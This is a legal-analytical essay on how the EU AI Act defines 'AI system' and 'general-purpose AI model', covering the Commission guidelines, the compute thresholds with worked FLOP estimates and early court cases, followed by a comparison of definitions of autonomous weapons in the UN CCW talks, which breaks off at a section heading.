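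Parliament's negotiators instead turned to the OECD's wording in March 2023, and the full Parliament adopted a text based on it on 14 June, citing legal certainty, harmonisation and wide acceptance. The definition named no techniques, which made it hard to evade but left almost nothing to distinguish AI from a word processor. A recital listed learning, reasoning and modelling as the key characteristics of AI, but the article itself included none of them. Only its phrase "varying levels of autonomy" could have separated AI from other software.

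ChatGPT came out five days after the date on the Council's text, so every later drafter had generative AI in mind. Parliament nevertheless removed "content" from the list of outputs, probably to stay close to the OECD's definition. It explained in a recital that content was a kind of prediction.

The OECD then revised its definition on 8 November 2023, during the EU talks. OECD's *What is AI?*, an explanatory article, shows the changes word by word. Nearly all of them had already appeared in EU texts: "content" in the Commission's draft, "infers" in the Council's, and "explicit or implicit" objectives in Parliament's. A month later the EU negotiators adopted the revised wording. The Council of Europe, a separate organisation, used the OECD's definition in its draft convention on AI that December.

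The OECD's definition ends with a separate sentence stating that AI systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment", which describes differences between systems but imposes no condition. The EU negotiators made one change of their own by moving both ideas into the main sentence, where autonomy became a requirement and adaptiveness became something a system "may" have.

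### Six elements that exclude very little

The European Commission's guidelines divide the final definition, in Article 3(1), into seven elements. The Commission released them on 6 February 2025, according to National Law Review's *Understanding the Scope of “Artificial Intelligence (AI) System” Definition* (2025), four days after the definition began to apply. It formally adopted them on 29 July as document C(2025) 5053.

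An AI system must first be machine-based. The Commission interprets this to include quantum computers and even biological systems that compute, so the requirement excludes little besides people calculating by hand.

The system must also operate with some autonomy, which a recital explains as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The Commission reads this broadly and excludes only software under full manual control. A system whose data is all entered by hand still meets the requirement if it generates the output by itself.

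The next phrase in the definition is "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". A system is adaptive if it changes its behaviour while in use, as a speech recogniser does when it adjusts to its owner's voice. The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, as the Commission confirms, so this element excludes no systems. If the drafters had written "exhibits", they would have excluded most language models, whose developers fix the internal numbers before release. Adaptiveness still matters for safety, as the OECD explains, because the results of tests done before release may not hold for a system that keeps learning. That is a reason to impose extra duties on adaptive systems, but it does not help to identify which systems are AI.

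The system must have objectives, "explicit or implicit". An explicit objective is one that a developer has written into the program, such as minimising an error score. An implicit one must be inferred from the system's rules or training data. In the OECD's example, a driving system has a rule to stop at red lights because its designers want to avoid accidents, though the code doesn't mention accidents. Trincado Castán reports a worry that the phrase invites science-fiction readings, in which machines have goals of their own. In practice, any program written for a purpose meets this requirement.

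The definition next covers the system's outputs, "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Commenting on the same "such as" in the 2021 draft, Boone pointed out that it makes the listed outputs only examples. Finally, the outputs must be able to influence "physical or virtual environments", and a virtual environment can simply be another piece of software.

A payroll program seems to have all six of these elements. It runs on a machine, works out each salary without further help, has an objective, and produces figures used to move money between accounts. If payroll software is not AI, it must be because it lacks the remaining element, that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".

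### What a system must infer

Machine-learning engineers use "inference" to mean a finished model turning an input into an output. A payroll program also turns inputs into outputs, so this meaning would not exclude any software. The European Commission therefore emphasizes the words "how to" in the definition, and reads them as referring to the phase in which developers build the system. On this reading, a system infers how to generate outputs if the machine derived its method from data, but not if a programmer wrote the method down.

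This works well for machine learning but badly for expert systems, whose methods people did write down. The legislators still wanted the Act to cover expert systems, so recital 12 adds a second route, through "logic- and knowledge-based approaches that infer from encoded knowledge". The two routes were entries (a) and (b) of the deleted annex, and have moved from a binding list to a recital. Trincado Castán thinks they are examples rather than a complete list, because the recital introduces them with the word "include" and because a closed list would defeat the purpose of adopting the OECD's wording. The Commission's guidelines treat them as the two relevant categories of technique and don't discuss a third.

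Recital 12 also excludes two kinds of software from the definition. One is software that follows "rules defined solely by natural persons", a phrase that comes from the Council's text. The other is "simpler traditional software systems or programming approaches". The Act does not define "simpler" or "traditional", so the Commission has had to interpret them.

### What the Commission leaves out

The guidelines place four groups of systems outside the definition, although the Commission warns against applying it mechanically and says that no list can be complete:

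- Systems for improving mathematical optimisation. These include machine-learning models that speed up an established calculation, such as the simulation of clouds in a weather forecast, or that help a satellite operator to share out bandwidth.
- Basic data processing. A database query for everyone who bought a product last month belongs here, and so does a dashboard that charts sales by region without recommending anything.
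- Classical heuristics, meaning rules of thumb that find a good answer when the perfect one would take too long.
- Simple prediction systems. The Commission's examples include forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average and estimating how many items a shop will sell each day.

The guidelines exclude the shop's method of ordering milk, which counted as an AI system under entry (c) of the old annex, so the Commission has at least dealt with the complaint about averages.

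The guidelines exclude the groups for different reasons, though. Basic data processing is excluded because it involves no learning or reasoning. The weather model learns, and may be a neural network, but it is excluded because it only speeds up an older calculation. The Commission excludes simple prediction systems "due to [their] performance", even though they may technically use machine learning. Anyone applying the guidelines therefore has to check how a system works, what job it does and how well it does it.

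### Four cases

Suppose the lender replaces its regression with two rules written by an employee. Applicants are overstretched if their debts exceed half their annual income, and the software refuses any overstretched applicant who has missed a payment. A program that applies these rules in a fixed order is not an AI system, because a person wrote all of it. But people also wrote the rules in MYCIN, a 1972 program that diagnosed patients from blood tests using knowledge gathered from doctors, and the European Commission gives early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI.

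An expert system seems to differ in having an inference engine, a general program that chooses which rules to apply and combines their conclusions. If the lender loaded its two rules into such an engine, the software would refuse the same applicants but would arguably become an AI system. The guidelines do little to clarify the boundary. Elsewhere in them, the Commission mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without saying how they differ from expert systems that count as AI.

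A linear regression raises the opposite problem, because here the machine does find the rule. Say a landlord wants to predict a building's heating use from the outside temperature. The regression fits a line

y = a + bx

where y is the heating used in a day, x is the temperature, and a and b are the numbers that make the squared errors on past days add up to as little as possible. If the building used 100 units at 0 degrees, 80 at 5 degrees and 60 at 10 degrees, the computer finds a = 100 and b = −4. It will then predict 72 units for a day at 7 degrees. Nobody told it that each degree saves four units.

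This is supervised learning, which the Commission otherwise counts as AI. Banks rely on a passage in the guidelines to keep regression out of the definition, but the passage is poorly drafted. It excludes systems used to accelerate or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". This could mean that regressions are excluded, or that systems for speeding up regressions are, in which case the passage would not exclude a regression that ranks loan applicants. The next sentence, about "those models" having the capacity to infer, fits the banks' reading slightly better.

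A traditional chess program uses a method called minimax. It lists its possible moves and the opponent's replies, scores each resulting position with a formula that a programmer wrote, and assumes the opponent will choose the reply with the lowest score. If one move leads to positions worth +3 or −5 and another to positions worth +1 or 0, the program chooses the second move, because its worst outcome is 0 instead of −5. Real programs apply the same principle many moves ahead.

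The Commission excludes a chess program that relies on search, calling it a classical heuristic, because it does not learn from data and may lack adaptability. Neither reason fits the rest of the guidelines, which count expert systems as AI although they don't learn from data either, and which treat adaptiveness as optional. The Commission also includes searching among the operations by which knowledge-based AI can "reason". The OECD, whose definition the EU adopted, treats Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, as an example of AI. It credits the machine's good moves largely to its ability "to reason about future trajectories in the game".

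It matters little whether the Act covers chess programs, but an employer could use the same method to assign tasks. A hand-written formula would score workers on their past behaviour, and a search would find the assignment with the highest total. The Act lists allocating tasks based on workers' behaviour as a high-risk use. If the search is only a classical heuristic, however, the software is not an "AI system" and the high-risk rules do not apply to it.

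The spam filter is an AI system, and seems the easiest of the four to classify, because the Commission uses it to illustrate supervised learning. Its developers train it on emails that people have marked "spam" or "not spam". But a spam filter can be a logistic regression. Such a filter often gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in an email, and blocks the email if the total is too high. The lender's spreadsheet does the same with income and missed payments. Trincado Castán uses such a filter to show how opaque machine learning can be, since it may give a high weight to an innocent word like "visit" for no reason anyone can see. So on the banks' reading, logistic regression is not AI, yet the same guidelines give an email filter built from one as an example of AI, even though the filter's job is less harmful than the spreadsheet's.

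### Do the exclusions follow from the text?

Excluding database queries and sales charts from the definition of an AI system is easy to defend, because the software only carries out rules that people wrote, but excluding regression is much harder to defend. The European Commission classes regression as "basic data processing", which it defines a few paragraphs later as work done without any "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage. Regression does not fit the Commission's own definition, because fitting a regression is modelling by any ordinary use of the word, and most machine learning textbooks begin with it.

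The Commission also suggests that long and settled use can indicate that a system does only basic data processing. Article 3(1) does not mention age. If age counted for much, the Act would tend to stop covering techniques as they became common, which is when they affect the most people. The OECD gives the example of software that reads printed text, which people widely considered AI until it became ordinary, though it still uses textbook AI methods. McCarthy complained that people stop calling something AI once it works, and a test based on age would write that habit into law. Such a test also fails to separate the Commission's own examples, because the Commission counts spam filters as AI systems, yet engineers have filtered spam with learned word weights for more than twenty years.

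Performance is no better as a criterion. The guidelines exclude all systems whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". Read literally, this would exclude a neural network that predicts no better than an average, so a vendor could take a product out of the Act's scope by making it perform worse. The Commission surely did not intend that, and all its examples are simple systems. But averages and regressions differ only in degree. If the landlord's regression ignored the temperature and fitted only a, the best value would be the average, 80 units. Adding the temperature gives a regression, and stacking many regressions in layers, with a simple non-linear step between them, gives a neural network. Article 3(1) sets no point in this progression at which a system becomes an AI system.

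The Commission can reply that Recital 12 obliges it to leave out "simpler traditional software systems", and that those words must exclude something beyond systems with human-written rules, or the legislators would not have needed them. A nineteenth-century method that can be run in a spreadsheet is a natural candidate. The drafting history also gives the Commission a little support, because the final Act omits the recital that named logistic regression. The OECD regards its definition as covering systems "from simple to complex" and warns that simple ones can still carry risk, but it also accepts that lawmakers may need further criteria to narrow the definition.

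Trincado Castán, writing before the guidelines existed, offers a more general defence. In his view, the definition was meant only to separate AI from other software, not to identify dangerous systems, because the Act sorts systems by risk later. The definition is therefore not flawed just because it excludes some software that is as risky as AI. If legislators had wanted to cover all software, they could have used one of the definitions of "software" or "computer program" already in EU law.

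This is probably right about what the legislators intended, but it doesn't justify excluding regression. Trincado Castán's own test is whether a system uses encoded rules or data to infer how to reach its goals. He puts SPSS, a common statistics package, outside the definition because it only processes data according to programmed rules. That is true of the package, but no programmer wrote the formula it produces from the lender's old loans. He also concedes that the line between AI and other software has little to do with the harm the law is meant to prevent.

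The Commission's position on regression rests legally on two undefined adjectives in a recital, and a recital cannot override the article itself. The Court of Justice could accept that position, but it might well decide the other way if it began with the article's words "infers ... how to generate outputs". Until a court rules, most companies will follow the Commission's guidelines. The Commission can change these at any time, and neither Parliament nor the Council can block a change, as either could have under the annex procedure that Boone criticised.

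### The 2026 amendments and the first court cases

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, amends the Act but leaves the definition of "AI system" in Article 3(1) unchanged. It adds definitions of small and medium-sized companies to Article 3 and rewrites one existing definition, that of "safety component".

The rewritten definition of "safety component" matters because AI that serves as one in a product such as a lift or a medical device can be high-risk. A recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the old wording was unclear and risked extending the high-risk category too far. Under the new wording, a system that only improves convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The legislators thus narrowed an over-inclusive definition that helps determine which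 systems carry high-risk duties, without needing to change the general definition of an AI system.

The amendments also weakened a duty that does depend on the general definition. Article 4 had required every company that provides or uses AI systems to ensure that its staff understood them. In principle, this covered an office with an AI spam filter. Companies now have to take measures to support such understanding but need not guarantee any particular level. The duty is light, but because of it, meeting the definition in Article 3(1) has some consequence even for harmless software.

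The Court of Justice has apparently not yet ruled on what "AI system" means. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) identified two cases that were, to his knowledge, the first before any EU court to invoke the Act's substantive rules. Both came from the Sofia District Court in Bulgaria and concern Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI. Article 86 did not yet apply when the Bulgarian court referred its questions, and Smith thought neither case could succeed under it for the time being.

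One case began with a customer who had not paid a telephone bill. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) reports that the customer wanted an explanation of how the company's software had calculated the fees. The Bulgarian court sent 17 questions to the EU's Court of Justice, and the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) sets them out in full. None of them is about whether the billing software is an AI system. If the software only multiplies minutes by a tariff, it follows rules that people wrote, and the Court could dismiss much of the case on that ground.

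The other case comes closer. In a dispute between two insurers, a court-appointed expert wrote a report with the help of software that, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026), simulates road accidents from data the expert enters. The Bulgarian court asks whether a "high-risk AI system" can include a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence". The word "or" is a problem because a program can generate automated outcomes without being AI. To answer properly, the Court would have to say which of the two it had in mind. It may not reach that question, however. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which lists the case as pending, notes that the relevant high-risk category covers systems that assist judicial authorities, and an expert witness is not a judicial authority.

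Even a dispute about a chatbot may not require the definition of "AI system". In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the Court in November on a Hungarian publisher's claim over Google's Gemini and analysed the claim under copyright law.

Data-protection law may help the lender's applicants more than any ruling on Article 3(1). According to EU Law Radar, the Court held in an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score counts as an automated decision if the bank deciding on the loan "draws strongly" on the score. The test depends on how the lender uses the score, so a score from a logistic regression can meet it as easily as one from a neural network.

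## "General-purpose AI model" in the EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties depend on what a system is used for, which is obvious for a credit score. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, describes the law as rules for "specific uses of AI". A system is high-risk mainly because its intended purpose is on the Act's list, and the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) states that purpose in its instructions and advertising.

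The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no provisions on AI without a particular purpose, although one example, OpenAI's GPT-3, was already famous. GPT-3, released in 2020, could summarise a contract, write a poem or draft a letter refusing a loan, and OpenAI did not have to specify which of these uses it was for. Under the proposal, a provider that named no high-risk purpose would have had no high-risk duties. A small firm that built a loan assessor on GPT-3 would have had all of those duties, including examining the training data for bias, even though it had never seen the data and could not change it.

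### From systems to models

The Council tried to close this gap first. Its text of November 2022 covered "general purpose AI systems", meaning systems that the provider intends to perform "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition, translation or answering questions. If customers might use such a system for a high-risk purpose, the provider would have had to meet a version of the high-risk requirements, which the Commission was to adapt later. Providers could have avoided this by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions, as long as they did so in good faith. Oddly, a program that only transcribes speech would have counted as general-purpose, because transcription is a generally applicable function.

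Parliament's text of June 2023 used the term "foundation model", which researchers at Stanford University had coined in 2021 for models that learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. A model is the trained set of parameters, and it becomes part of a system when someone adds an interface and other components. Writing duties for models allowed Parliament to regulate developers directly, whatever their customers did later. It wanted developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, with no exception for small models.

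In autumn 2023, Parliament and Spain, which was chairing the Council, moved towards a compromise with heavier duties for the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy then opposed binding rules for foundation models. In a joint paper that November, the three governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI and that the Act should therefore regulate applications. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for the models themselves. Developers would follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, which are short documents on what a model can do and where it fails. They would face no penalties at first.

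This was the Act's original logic, and it is close to Waller's case for regulating activities. It also suited Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, young companies that were building such models and had lobbied against strict rules. But as the loan assessor example shows, if every binding duty falls on whoever applies a model, much of the burden falls on firms that cannot inspect or repair it. Parliament's negotiators refused to give way, and for some weeks the dispute put the whole Act in doubt.

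The two sides settled on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. Every provider of a "general-purpose AI model" would have binding but fairly light duties, and providers of models with "systemic risk" would have heavier ones. The three governments failed to keep models out of the law, but they did get a high threshold for the heavier duties, as well as codes of practice that companies can use to show they comply.

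### What makes a model general

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other systems. How the provider sells the model does not matter, so a language model marketed only as a legal assistant still counts if it meets these criteria. The definition mentions self-supervision (learning by predicting hidden parts of the data, such as the next word of a text) only as an example of a training method. It excludes models used for research or prototyping before they are put on the market.

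This is close to a capability-based definition, but it does not list the tasks, so someone has to decide how to count them. A model that translates between any two of 100 languages performs 9,900 tasks if each language pair and direction counts separately, but only one if all translation counts as a single task. The Act does not define "distinct", "competently", "wide range" or "AI model".

A provider whose model meets the definition must write technical documentation, give information to the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers can be exempt from the first two duties, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

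### The 10²³ criterion

In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission accepts that nobody can list the tasks precisely and offers a proxy. A model should normally count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech), images from text, or video from text. The Commission chose language because a model that can generate it can communicate, store knowledge and reason. It included images and video because a model that generates them from text can produce a very wide range of content.

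The threshold comes from a recital, which states that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the draft guidelines set it at 10²² FLOP for models that generate text or images. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the draft with the final version, which raised the threshold tenfold to 10²³ FLOP. The Commission says it made the change because several of the small models in its original sample came from universities and non-profits, and so were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. They may have been unrepresentative, but who trained a model has little to do with how general it is.

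Two of the eight unnamed models in the Commission's final sample also fall on the opposite side of the compute threshold from where the recital would suggest. One is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters that was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP and puts it below the threshold. The other has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP and puts it above.

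An image model in the sample lies almost exactly on the line. For this one the Commission multiplied hours of chip use by speed. The developer used 200,000 chip-hours, each chip could perform at most 300 trillion operations per second, and the Commission assumed that the chips achieved half of that:

C ≈ 200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

The guidelines allow estimates an error of 30 per cent, so the developer could honestly report a figure on either side.

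The exact number matters little. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls it "not an absolute rule". Under the guidelines, a model above the threshold is not general-purpose if it is narrow, and a versatile model counts as general-purpose even below the threshold. The guidelines give ten examples, and the answers in the last column assume that each specialised model is competent only at its speciality.

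| What the model is for | FLOP | Meets the criterion, according to the Commission | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad range of text from the internet | 10²⁴ | Yes | Likely |
| Text, but without a wide range of tasks | 10²² | No | No |
| Transcribing speech | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Reading text aloud | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Raising the resolution of images | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Filling in damaged images | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
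| Playing chess or video games | 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Modelling weather or physical systems | 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Making music from prompts and lyrics | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Making sound effects, with poor speech | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |

In six of the ten examples, the Commission finds that a model meets the criterion but is not a general-purpose AI model. The Commission presumably chose awkward cases, so six in ten is not the criterion's error rate. It also misapplied the criterion in two of the six, which involve models that sharpen or repair photographs. The criterion covers models that make images from text, but these models start from an image, so neither meets it.

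### A large model with one task

A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose under the Act, however much compute is used to train it. Suppose a company trains such a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model meets the indicative criterion for generality, because it generates text and took 200 times the compute in the criterion, but Article 3(63) requires a wide range of tasks. Its training compute also exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, where the Act's presumption of high-impact capabilities begins, but that presumption applies only to models that are already general-purpose.

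Excluding a transcriber seems right, since being expensive to train does not make it a danger to society. But it is difficult to establish that a model does only one thing. If the company started from a large language model and trained it further on recordings, the result might still be able to answer questions. It would then count as general-purpose, because the test is what the model can do. If it also translated and summarised the recordings, the company and the Commission could reasonably disagree about whether three related tasks make a wide range.

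The Commission's exclusion of the music generator is harder to justify. It treats generating images from text as flexible enough to "readily accommodate a wide range of distinct tasks", but treats generating music from text as one narrow task. A jingle, a film score and a lullaby seem about as distinct as a logo, a book cover and a holiday card. A recital also describes large generative models as a typical example of general-purpose models because they can generate content such as text, audio, images and video. The exclusion matters because the duty to publish a summary of training content applies only to general-purpose models. Songwriters have as much reason as illustrators to want that summary, so the definition, as the Commission reads it, is under-inclusive here.

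A model that only designs proteins would fall outside the Act's rules on systemic risk, even if it could help someone design a toxin. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health, but the rules apply only to general-purpose models, and the Commission could not extend them to a protein-design model by designating it. To cover such a model, drafters would have to name the dangerous capability or the use.

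### Systemic risk and the most advanced models

A general-purpose model is in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Article 51 presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider of an upper-tier model must also test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. As *Training Compute Thresholds* notes, the corresponding threshold in the Biden order was 10²⁶ FLOP and triggered only reporting requirements.

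The definition in Article 3(64) is relative. The European Commission states that it does not refer to a fixed level of capabilities, so the threshold rises as the best models improve. This fits awkwardly with Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk partly by harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. A model that could help someone cause such harm in 2024 can still do so after better models have come out. It was similarly unclear whether US limits on exported computers were meant to deny others a particular capability or to preserve a lead. Article 3(64) compares models with the most advanced ones, although the harms in Article 3(65) are a reason to focus on what a model can do. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) argues that the Act has turned systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category instead of resolving what it means.

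The 10²⁵ figure is a proxy for this moving standard, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends such proxies by arguing that capabilities tend to improve with compute. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explained that the number was meant to capture the most advanced models, which then cost tens of millions of euros each to train and were made by a handful of companies.

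### Two models above and below the line

The guidelines also use the 6ND formula for language models, by which training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 63 times the 10²³ in the criterion. If the model generates text and learned from a broad range of it, it is almost certainly a general-purpose AI model. Its training compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Act does not presume systemic risk, and an error of 30 per cent in the estimate would not change that.

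A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens gives

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Meta published these figures for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024. The model is general-purpose and its training compute is almost four times the upper threshold, so the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. Meta lets anyone download the model, but the open-source exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk. Because the model was on the market before 2 August 2025, Meta has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

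The 70-billion-parameter model could still pass the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations if its provider trained it on about 8.8 trillion more tokens. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so further training adds to the total.

Developers also have to know which operations to count. For the 10²³ criterion, they count only operations that directly contribute to adjusting the parameters. For 10²⁵, the provider must count nearly everything that adds to the model's capabilities, including generating private training data. If it generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, it counts all 100. It need not count safety tests, failed experiments or the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from. Excluding the parent model's training can make the compute counted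 for a capable small model much lower than the compute it took to produce.

### Contesting and designating

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. It may learn this before training starts, because companies book computing power in advance. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception, usually because it is less capable than the most advanced models. The provider must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast test results, and its arguments must manifestly call the presumption into question. The heavier duties continue while the Commission decides.

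The Commission will not accept a provider's argument that it has already made its model safe. In the Commission's view, such a model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing.

Because the standard is relative, a rebuttal should get easier as the best models improve. A company that trained a close copy of Llama 3.1 405B today would exceed the threshold but could show that newer models are far better. The Act appears to offer no similar rebuttal to a provider whose model was among the best when it notified the Commission but has since fallen behind.

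The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, the training compute and the kinds of input and output. The annex also lists test results and the model's reach, which is presumed to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The 70-billion-parameter model might well have that many. Reach matters separately from capability because a mediocre model can do widespread harm if enough businesses rely on it.

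The European Commission's *Article 52* allows a provider to ask for a reassessment of a designation only after six months and with new evidence.

### Modifying someone else's model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further on their own data. The guidelines treat such a company as the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train it on another 5 trillion tokens. A hospital that trains the model on a few million medical records would use far less.

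A company whose changes to a model exceed the compute threshold has to document only those changes and any new data, unless the original model carried systemic risk. In that case, the modified model also carries systemic risk, and the company takes on the heavier duties that apply to such models. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently use that much compute and describes the rule as forward-looking.

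The rule works less well when the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original figure. The guidelines then substitute a third of 10²³ for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model had kept its figures secret, the modifier's threshold would drop from 5 trillion tokens to about 80 billion. A modifier whose training fell between those amounts would take on duties only because the developer had not published its figures.

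A fixed fraction also excludes modifications that use little compute but have large effects. The Commission's underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A company might remove a model's safety training with very little compute. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat that company as a provider, but the company would have had little warning.

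### The power to change the threshold

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the 10²⁵ figure by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The European Commission's *Article 51* still has 10²⁵ in the text as of 27 July 2026, when amendments to the Act came into force. The Commission appears not to have changed the figure since.

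Before the rules began to apply in August 2025, France asked for an update to the threshold for AI models with "systemic risk" (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By that July, Germany had joined the request, and both governments wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). Both had opposed binding rules in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned of the technology's dangers, also supported revising the threshold.

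The Commission's Joint Research Centre published six studies in October 2025, including work on compute thresholds and on a model's reach (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, 2025). The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the compute threshold and, lower on the list, the criteria for systemic risk (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). In April 2026, however, the Commission still had not committed to an update. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ in the following months.

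If the threshold is meant to single out the most advanced models, it has become over-inclusive by the Act's own definition, because it covers tens of models. If it were raised to 10²⁶, it would no longer cover Llama 3.1 405B or any other model between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, unless the Commission designated them one by one. Whether that would be safe depends on what those models can do, and the threshold was supposed to spare officials from assessing that case by case.

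US officials repeatedly raised their limit on exported computers, on evidence that auditors found thin, whereas the Commission has collected more evidence but not changed its threshold. The delay became more costly for companies on 2 August 2026, when the rules on models became enforceable, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. The Commission can now fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

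## "Autonomous weapon" in the UN talks

The European Commission can interpret the AI Act, amend its thresholds and fine companies that break it. Nobody has similar authority over the term "autonomous weapon". A weapons treaty binds only the states that join it, so states have to agree on its wording. They have been trying to do so in Geneva since 2014.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its five protocols set specific rules on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, fragments that X-rays cannot detect, and explosives left behind after a war. In 2013 the members agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. Informal meetings began the next year, and a Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. The convention's 128 members decide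 by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

In 2023 the members asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", again by consensus, and to leave open whether the instrument would be a treaty. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, revised a draft known as the rolling text throughout the talks. Its opening paragraph describes a "lethal autonomous weapon system". Delegates call this paragraph a "working characterisation", but it serves as a scope definition because the later rules apply to the systems it describes.

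### Five definitions

The US Department of Defense wrote its definition for internal use. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, covers weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon counts even if an operator is watching and can override it. Covered weapons undergo extra testing, and some need approval by senior officials, so the department could use a broad definition. It exempted a few things, including mines.

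The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses similar words for a different purpose. In its 2021 position, it describes autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". Once someone activates the weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a "target profile", such as the heat and shape of a vehicle. The user does not choose which vehicle it strikes and may not know when or where the strike will happen. The ICRC wants new law to ban some of these weapons and restrict the rest.

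China gave the experts a list of five basic characteristics of an autonomous weapon in 2018. The weapon must be lethal, work without human intervention or control during the entire task, be impossible to stop once started, and kill regardless of conditions and targets. It must also "evolve", meaning that it learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected. An army has little use for a weapon like that. China said in the same year that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but under its own list such a ban would not have required it to give up anything.

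British military doctrine of 2011, repeated with small changes in 2017, reserved "autonomous" for systems that can understand "higher-level intent and direction" and decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight. Simpler systems counted as automated. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that this put Britain out of step with other governments, and the defence ministry later dropped the definition without replacing it. The definition has also become easier to meet since 2011, when machines that understood intent looked remote. Commercial language models can now turn a loosely worded instruction into a plan and carry it out.

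The UN experts' wording is closest to the American one. The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes weapons and components that together can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

| Definition | What the weapon does | What people do not do | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | "select and engage targets" | Intervene further after activation | Mines exempt |
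| ICRC, 2021 | "select and apply force to targets" | Intervene | None, though the ICRC explains it through sensors and a target profile |
| China, 2018 | Kills | Intervene or control, at any point in the task | Unstoppable, indiscriminate, evolving |
| UK, 2011 and 2017 | Decides on a course of action | Need to oversee or control | Understands intent |
| UN rolling text, December 2025 | "identify, select, and engage a target" | Intervene in those three tasks | "Lethal", but use against objects still counts; exclusions possible later |

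### What "lethal" would exclude

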